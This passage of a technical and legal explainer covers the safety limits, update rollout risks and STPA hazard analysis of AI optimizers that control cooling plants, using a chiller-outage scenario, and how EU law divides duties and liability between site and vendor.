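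A safety envelope sits between the controller and the valves. Its rules are fixed and have no learned parameters, so nightly training cannot loosen them. One rule stops a valve from moving more than 10 percentage points per cycle from the last command carried out. That rule alone would let a closed valve open fully in ten cycles, or 50 minutes. The six small steps in the cooling example show the same weakness.

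Another fixed rule lets a valve's controller leave shadow mode after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, and sends it back if the measured rate reaches 60%. Those thresholds look loose, and a site would want to choose its own. As a further barrier, the system sends commands only to units that its register lists as live.

Ali and colleagues also show why nightly learning needs limits. When they replayed 60 days of hotel records through the learning program as originally specified, the valve positions it chose drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's. Their remedies include a penalty for straying from the deployed controller's choices. For the live trial, they set a target in advance of a median difference of no more than 5 points from a frozen reference version over four weeks. They haven't reported interim results.

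The learned controller has run only in shadow mode. Since September 19, 2026, a frozen version has been making recommendations for 104 units, but nobody carries them out. The paper therefore provides good evidence that a team can build such a procedure on cheap local hardware, but none yet that the controller saves energy or keeps guests comfortable.

The system's temperature forecaster changes far more often. It adjusts its weights after every five-minute cycle, which would make about 105,000 versions a year, too many to review individually. Instead, the software discards impossible readings and limits how much one bad reading can change the weights. In a replay of 18 months of hotel data, the forecaster's average error for the main air handlers was about 0.4 °C, with no separate retraining. This result is encouraging, but the forecasts don't yet influence the valve controller, so a bad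 forecast can't move a valve.

### One update at forty sites

A site may approve its updates carefully and still share a fault with every other customer of the same vendor. For example, if a vendor serves 40 sites and each has a 1% chance a year of receiving a bad update, the expected number of failures is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 a year. This is true whether the sites get separate updates or the same one, but a bad shared update would affect all 40 sites at once.

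| | Separate, independent updates | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected site failures a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 33% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more failures | 6% | 1% |
| Chance that all 40 sites fail | Practically zero | 1% |

If sites are updated separately, one of them has a failure about once every two and a half years, and the vendor's engineers can concentrate on that site. A shared update leaves nearly every year free of failures, but when one happens, the vendor gets 40 calls at once and may not have enough people to answer them.

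A single site's own risk is 1% either way, so its managers could reasonably ignore the difference unless their backup data center uses the same optimizer. A company that keeps a second data center as a backup loses much of the benefit if a single update can overheat both. The same applies to a bank and its payment processor, or to several hospitals in one city, and they may not know that they share a vendor.

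Retraining on each site's own data produces different weights at each site, so a broken sensor that spoils one site's model should not affect the others. But many sites usually share the same training program, gateway software and cloud host. Frequent local retraining may therefore pose less risk to many sites at once than an occasional software update, although it creates more review work.

Unrelated owners of Deye inverters all depended on the same manufacturer, so they lost equipment for the same reason and had to wait for the same company. A single owner could not have predicted this by looking only at an inverter that was working normally.

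A vendor can reduce the danger by releasing updates in stages. Suppose it sends each update to one site, then four more, then ten, then the remaining 25, and waits after each stage. Suppose also that monitoring has an 80% chance of catching a bad update at each stage before the next begins.

| Sites added | Chance that a bad update gets this far | Expected sites affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
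| 4 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

A bad update now reaches an average of 2.4 sites instead of 40, which cuts expected failures from 0.4 to 0.024 a year. The chance that all 40 sites receive a bad update in any year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12,500.

This depends on the fault appearing during the wait. An update that fails only in very hot weather could pass every stage in April and then fail at every site in July. If half of all bad updates were like that, the average would be about 21 sites. The vendor can improve its chances of catching such faults by including a hot-climate site and a heavily loaded site in the early stages, and by testing the new version on data from past heat waves.

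The health check between stages matters as much as the waiting time, because a false "healthy" result allows a bad update to continue to the next stage, as happened in Azure's ExpressRoute outage. For an optimizer, several days of predictions that match the measured temperatures are a much better reason to continue than the fact that the software started.

Every site would also prefer to wait until others have tested an update, but if they all delayed, nobody would find the faults. The vendor could offer a discount to a site with spare cooling and experienced staff in return for taking updates early. Security repairs may have to go out within hours, because attackers may already be using the flaw and each day of delay leaves the remaining sites exposed. A site can make these urgent updates safer by having its operators use fallback control during installation, and by keeping its own gate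 and limits out of the vendor's update.

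## How duties are divided between site and vendor

A site can approve every update and still have nobody assigned to mark a chiller as out of service in the optimizer. Such gaps are hard to find by reading a contract, because each company's list of duties can look complete on its own. STPA, the hazard analysis method used for the example plant's control structure, starts from the damage and works back to the people and programs that could cause it. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps: name the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe commands, and work out how each one could happen.

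### A chiller that only looks available

Suppose the example plant has three chillers that can each remove 800 kW of heat, and the site now lets the optimizer start and stop them as well as choose the supply setpoint.

The loss to prevent is an overheated data hall, with damaged servers or interrupted services. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the plant that leads to a loss if conditions worsen. Here the hazard is that the running chillers, plus any that can start in time, couldn't keep the hall's air below 32 °C if the server load rose. The plant can spend a whole night in this state without damage if the load stays low.

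The control structure keeps the controllers from the earlier diagram, with the local gate between the optimizer and the BMS, and gains three more parties:

- **Site management** decides what the optimizer may do, signs the contracts and directs the maintenance staff.
- **The cloud host** runs the computers. It sends nothing to the chillers, but it can stop the optimizer by losing power or suspending the vendor's account.
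- **The integrator** connected the BMS to the gateway and chose which signals the optimizer would receive. It left after commissioning.

One night, events run as follows:

1. At 10:00 p.m., a technician isolates chiller 2 for maintenance by closing its valves by hand and locking off the compressor's power. The chiller's own controller has a separate power supply, so it continues to report the chiller as available.
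2. The heat load is 700 kW, and chillers 1 and 3 are running. The optimizer calculates that one chiller would be cheaper, counts chiller 2 as a spare, and stops chiller 3 at 10:20.
3. At 10:40, a large computing job raises the load to 1,500 kW. The optimizer tells chiller 2 to start, and nothing happens.
4. Chiller 1 removes 800 kW, and the other 700 kW heats the hall. The two-hour switching limit from the trials with Trane would normally keep chiller 3 off until 12:20 a.m.

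If the hall warms from 24 °C at 0.5 °C a minute, as in the earlier example, it reaches its temperature limit at 10:56. The 26 °C trigger starts fallback control at 10:44. The transfer takes one minute and the recovery eight, so the warming stops at 10:53, at 30.5 °C, if the fallback rules override the two-hour limit and start chiller 3.

But the fallback rules read the same status signal as the optimizer, so one false signal can make both fail. If the rules try chiller 2 first and wait five minutes for it, the recovery ends at 10:58, with the hall at 33 °C.

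### The unsafe command and its causes

STPA looks for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For "stop chiller 3", they are:

| Type | At the example plant |
|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The optimizer stops chiller 3 while chiller 2 is isolated |
| Missing when the plant needs it | The optimizer leaves chiller 3 running after its water flow has failed, and only the chiller's own cut-out protects it |
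| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The optimizer stops chiller 3 before its replacement has shown that it can cool |
| In force for too long or too short a time | Chiller 3 stays off after the load has risen |

The first row describes what happened at 10:20. A full statement of the unsafe command includes its context: the optimizer stops chiller 3 while chiller 2 is isolated and chiller 1 can't carry the load that may arrive within two hours. The same command would be sensible if chiller 2 were working. A range check wouldn't catch the unsafe command, as with the valve command in Singapore.

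Several of the causes are on the site's side. The technician recorded the job in the maintenance system, which the BMS doesn't read. The operator who issued the permit knew about the job but had no way to enter it where the optimizer would read it. The gate checked supply setpoints but let start and stop commands through unchecked.

Others are on the vendor's side. The optimizer treated chiller 2's "available" status as a guarantee that it would start, although it hadn't run for three weeks. Its objective assigned a value to energy but not to spare cooling. The vendor's engineers had tested the software on past data in which every available chiller started on command. When chiller 2 failed to start, an alert went to the vendor's support queue, where nobody would read it until morning.

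Two causes lie on the boundary between site and vendor. The integrator had linked the optimizer's "available" signal to a BMS variable that showed only that the chiller's controller had power. And when the optimizer sent the command to start chiller 2, the BMS returned an acceptance message that confirmed only that it had written a variable, as in the water tank prototype.

Neither company could have found all of these causes alone. The site can't read the optimizer's objective, and the vendor doesn't know how the technicians isolate a chiller. The analysis therefore needs engineers from both companies and someone who does the maintenance. STPA gives no probabilities, so it can show that this sequence is possible but not how often to expect it.

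### One owner for each requirement

Each cause implies a requirement to prevent it. Each requirement in the table has a single owner, who can ask for help but is responsible for the result.

| Requirement | Owner |
|---|---|
| Decide how much spare cooling the hall must have | Site's facility manager |
| Mark a chiller unavailable in the BMS before isolating it, and clear the mark only after a test run | Site's maintenance supervisor |
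| Refuse any stop command that would leave too little working capacity | Site's control engineer |
| Let fallback control restart a chiller early when the hall reaches 26 °C | Site's control engineer |
| Check every year that each status signal matches the machine's real state | Site's control engineer |
| Hand over a written definition of every signal | Integrator's project engineer |
| Count a chiller as a spare only if it has started successfully in the past week | Vendor's lead engineer |
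| Confirm that a replacement is cooling before stopping another chiller | Vendor's lead engineer |
| Report a failed start to the control room within a minute | Vendor's support manager |

When the gate receives a stop command, it adds up the capacity of the chillers that would still be running and any spares that could start at once, then compares the total with the highest load the hall may see in the next two hours. With chiller 2 marked unavailable and chiller 3 about to begin its two-hour wait, only chiller 1 counts. Its 800 kW is less than the 1,500 kW the hall may need, so the gate refuses the command. If chiller 2 were working, the total would be 1,600 kW and chiller 3 could stop.

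Before this analysis, nobody was responsible for checking that the status signals were still accurate. The integrator had tested them on the day of installation and left. The vendor used them as delivered. The site's control engineer didn't know that an outside program relied on a signal the BMS used only to color an icon on a screen.

Spare cooling had the opposite problem, because each party thought the other was protecting it. The vendor's engineers assumed that the BMS would refuse to stop the last spare chiller, as many control systems do. The site's managers assumed that the optimizer had such a limit, because the sales proposal had mentioned redundancy. A good way to expose this kind of mistake is to ask each party to point to the line of logic that provides the protection.

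The cloud host has no row because it did nothing to cause this sequence. It would appear in an analysis of a lost connection, so a site needs to work through more than one scenario before writing a contract.

### From the requirements to a contract

CISA and ASD's ACSC want clear roles partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They also suggest further contract terms. Vendors should supply a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components) and explain where the models come from and who hosts them. The site should audit the AI system for security or obtain proof that the vendor has done so. A data policy should cover where the site's data may be stored and how it travels. The agencies also recommend regular review meetings that include the vendor.

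These are good terms, but most concern security and disclosure. A vendor could comply with all of them and still stop chiller 3, since none defines "available" or sets a reserve of cooling. General guidance can't do that for every plant, so the site should attach its own table of requirements to the contract, naming the company responsible for each.

The commercial terms need the same attention, because a site often has no contract with the cloud host and so depends on what the host has promised the vendor.

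| Term | What the site should ask | What could go wrong at the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Does any company in the chain exclude uses in which a failure could harm people or property? | The vendor may be breaking the host's terms by running the optimizer |
| Notice of changes | How long before a change to the software, the model or the host will the site hear about it? | The host retires a service at a month's notice, and the vendor passes the news on a week before |
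| Audit | May the site see the test results for each model version? | The vendor offers a security certificate that doesn't cover how well the model predicts |
| Incident cooperation | How soon will an engineer join an investigation, and how long does each company keep its logs? | The host deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone asks for them |
| Continuity | What happens if the host suspends the vendor's account? | An unpaid bill stops the optimizer, and the site learns of it from the watchdog |
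| Liability | What is the most that each company would pay, and to whom? | The damage is several times the limit |

A cap on the vendor's liability can leave the site with most of the loss from an outage. In the earlier example, the optimizer saved $5 an hour and the vendor's fee was 40% of that, or $17,520 a year. Suppose the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, a common formula in software contracts. If the optimizer causes an outage that costs $100,000, the site bears at least $82,480 of it.

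The host's liability to the vendor may be capped even lower. If the vendor pays the host $300 a month on the same terms, it could recover at most $3,600 for an outage caused by the host's mistake, and the site could claim nothing from the host directly. A vendor that promised the site full compensation would have to pay the difference itself or buy insurance. The vendor may well refuse, in which case the site should budget for the loss.

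### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the site is the deployer. The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU when customers use their AI's output in the EU, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* explains. A US vendor couldn't avoid the Act by calculating a German plant's setpoints in Virginia.

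The heaviest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep any logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer has to suspend its use and tell the provider.

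*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

### Is a cooling optimizer a safety component?

In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers "safety components". The Act's explanation, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, describes these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The sectors are critical digital infrastructure (which could include a data center), road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Oil refining isn't listed, so a refinery's optimizer would normally fall outside this part of the Act, even though its failure could be far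 more dangerous than an overheated data hall.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft sets three conditions for AI in infrastructure to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, it must help to manage or operate infrastructure in one of the listed sectors, and the company using it must be one that a government has designated a "critical entity". The same optimizer could therefore be high-risk at one data center and not at another. The company doesn't have to tell the vendor about its designation and can instead demand a compliant product when it buys. If it forgets to do so, the vendor may not know that any of these duties apply.

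None of the European Commission's draft examples is a cooling optimizer, but several come close.

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center | Yes | Has a direct safety function |
| Adjusts traffic lights to match live traffic | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyzes traffic flow without changing anything | No | Provides information only |
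| Optimizes a digital network | No | Has no direct safety function |
| Helps optimize an electricity grid by forecasting demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

An energy-saving optimizer has a similar purpose to the network and grid examples, and McCann FitzGerald reports that the draft excludes systems designed to improve performance, efficiency or cost. But a closed-loop optimizer also acts directly on equipment, as the traffic light system does.

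The July amendment partly supports the vendor's side of this argument. The European Union now defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that a company uses solely for performance optimization unrelated to safety doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety".

Because the definition mentions property but the exception doesn't, on a literal reading an energy optimizer that could ruin servers but couldn't hurt anyone stays outside the high-risk class, while one whose failure could injure people comes back in. A court might read the two provisions together and reach a different result. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that under the Commission's draft, AI with no safety purpose can also count as a safety component because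 of the consequences of its failure. The draft dates from May, before the amendment became law, and consultation on it ran until July 23.

An ordinary cooling optimizer is therefore probably not high-risk if independent local controls keep the hall safe when it fails. The case for that classification is weaker if the optimizer can stop the last working chiller and no on-site control would block the command. It is also weaker if the vendor advertises the optimizer as protection against overheating, because the classification takes the provider's stated purpose into account. A vendor that promotes fast liquid cooling agents for reducing temperature spikes could weaken its own case by describing that benefit as overheating protection.

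A vendor can't avoid the high-risk class by adding an approval button. The European Commission writes in the draft that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The Commission also treats several AI programs that work toward one purpose as a single system, so splitting the optimizer into a predictor and a chooser wouldn't avoid the high-risk class either.

### When the site changes the optimizer's purpose

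A site can take on the vendor's legal duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act, a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as the provider. Suppose a designated data center bought an optimizer to save energy, then removed its old temperature alarms and relied on the optimizer's predictions to warn of overheating. It would then probably be the provider of a high-risk system, even though it didn't write the system and can't inspect it.

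In that case, the European Union now requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the site with all of the duties but without the documentation it needs to assess compliance. A site should check the terms for that sentence before it gives the optimizer any new job.

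The provider of a system that is high-risk from the start must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could require a vendor to get more information or access from its cloud host than the host's standard terms offer. Breaking either of these rules can lead to a fine.

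A vendor that lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system into service before the deadline can keep installing the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. It isn't clear whether nightly retraining could add up to a significant design change. New weights from the same training program look like ordinary upkeep, but a new objective or the power to stop chillers looks much more like a new design.

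The July amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticizes this as a two-year gap in protection. The gap is smaller than that suggests, because the same amendment delays the AI Act's own rules for AI in products until the same day. The criticism will be much stronger if the Commission's requirements are late or weaker than the AI Act's. For a cooling plant, the change matters mainly if a manufacturer builds AI into a chiller as a safety component.

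### Product liability and remote processing

The AI Act sets duties but doesn't specify who pays for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, specifies this for some kinds of harm. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

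A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defense if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A vendor that retrains a model every night would struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for the latest version.

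The owner of the overheated hall, however, could not claim under the directive. Only people can claim under it, for injury or for damage to their property, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If a fault in an optimizer injured a technician, the technician could claim against the vendor, and no contract between the vendor and the site could remove that right. The site would have to recover the cost of its ruined servers under its contract or other national law, so the $17,520 cap could still apply.

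The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, makes manufacturers responsible for the cybersecurity of products with digital elements. Remote data processing counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or is responsible for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A gateway that a vendor sells to fetch setpoints from its own cloud service seems to meet both conditions, so the vendor would have to fix vulnerabilities in both the gateway and the cloud service. An optimizer that the vendor offers purely as an online service, with nothing installed at the site, may fall outside the Act.

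Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026, and most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. The July amendment to the AI Act confirms that a high-risk AI system can satisfy that act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. Security rules are of limited help here, because even a perfectly secure service would have sent the same command to stop chiller 3.

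### Should the site keep full responsibility?

One view is that the site should keep full responsibility because it controls the hazard. Only the site can physically reach a chiller, keep a spare one running, install a gate or move the servers' work elsewhere. It also chose to connect the optimizer. If responsibility is split, each party can wait for the other to act while the hall warms, as the vendor and the site did over spare cooling. When one company is responsible, regulators, insurers and staff know whom to contact.

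In their joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC address most of their advice to infrastructure owners and operators, who should demand transparency from vendors, test the AI and keep control of critical functions. Owners need bargaining power to make such demands, and a small site dealing with a large vendor may not have it.

The opposing view is that the vendor should take on more of the duties, because only the vendor can inspect and change the model, and it may be the first to notice a fault that several plants share.

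The vendor's financial incentives also support this second view. In the earlier example of 40 sites, releasing updates in stages cut the expected number of failures from 0.4 to 0.024 a year. At $100,000 a failure, that saves the sites a total of $37,600 a year. If staged releases cost the vendor $20,000 a year, they are clearly worth doing overall. But if the vendor's liability is capped at $17,520 a failure, it avoids only about $6,600 a year in payments. It would therefore lose money on staged releases, unless its customers would leave after a failure or pay extra for the precaution.

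If the cap were removed and the vendor paid for every overheated hall, whatever the cause, the site would have less reason to keep its chiller status up to date. One bad update at all 40 sites would also cost the vendor $4 million, which a startup might not have. A site that negotiates a higher cap should also ask for proof of insurance, because a higher cap is little help if the first large claim bankrupts the vendor.

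The two views conflict less than they appear to, because "responsibility" can mean keeping the hall safe or paying when something fails. The site should remain responsible for safety, since a contract can't keep the hall cool. The site has to be able to run the plant safely even if the optimizer sends the worst command it can. Whoever caused the failure should pay for it. If the vendor skipped an agreed test before installing a model, it should pay for the damage the test would have prevented, up to a limit high enough to make the test worth running. If the site failed to mark chiller 2 as unavailable, the site should bear the loss.

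In many real cases, more than one party would share responsibility. In the example, the maintenance supervisor, the integrator and the vendor's lead engineer could each have stopped the chain of events. A contract can set each party's share of responsibility in advance, or name an independent engineer to decide it. Either is likely to be cheaper than a lawsuit over whose mistake came first.

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divides the work along similar lines, with separate recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers and the owners of critical infrastructure. It creates no right to compensation, so a site can use it as a checklist in negotiations but can't enforce it against a vendor.

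Neither company should be able to shift the blame to the person on shift. Social Europe argues that when new technology creates new risks at work, those who design, manufacture and deploy it should be accountable, not the workers. That makes both the vendor and the site accountable. At 10:40 p.m., the operator had 16 minutes and a screen that wrongly showed chiller 2 as available, and had had no say in the decisions that led to that error.
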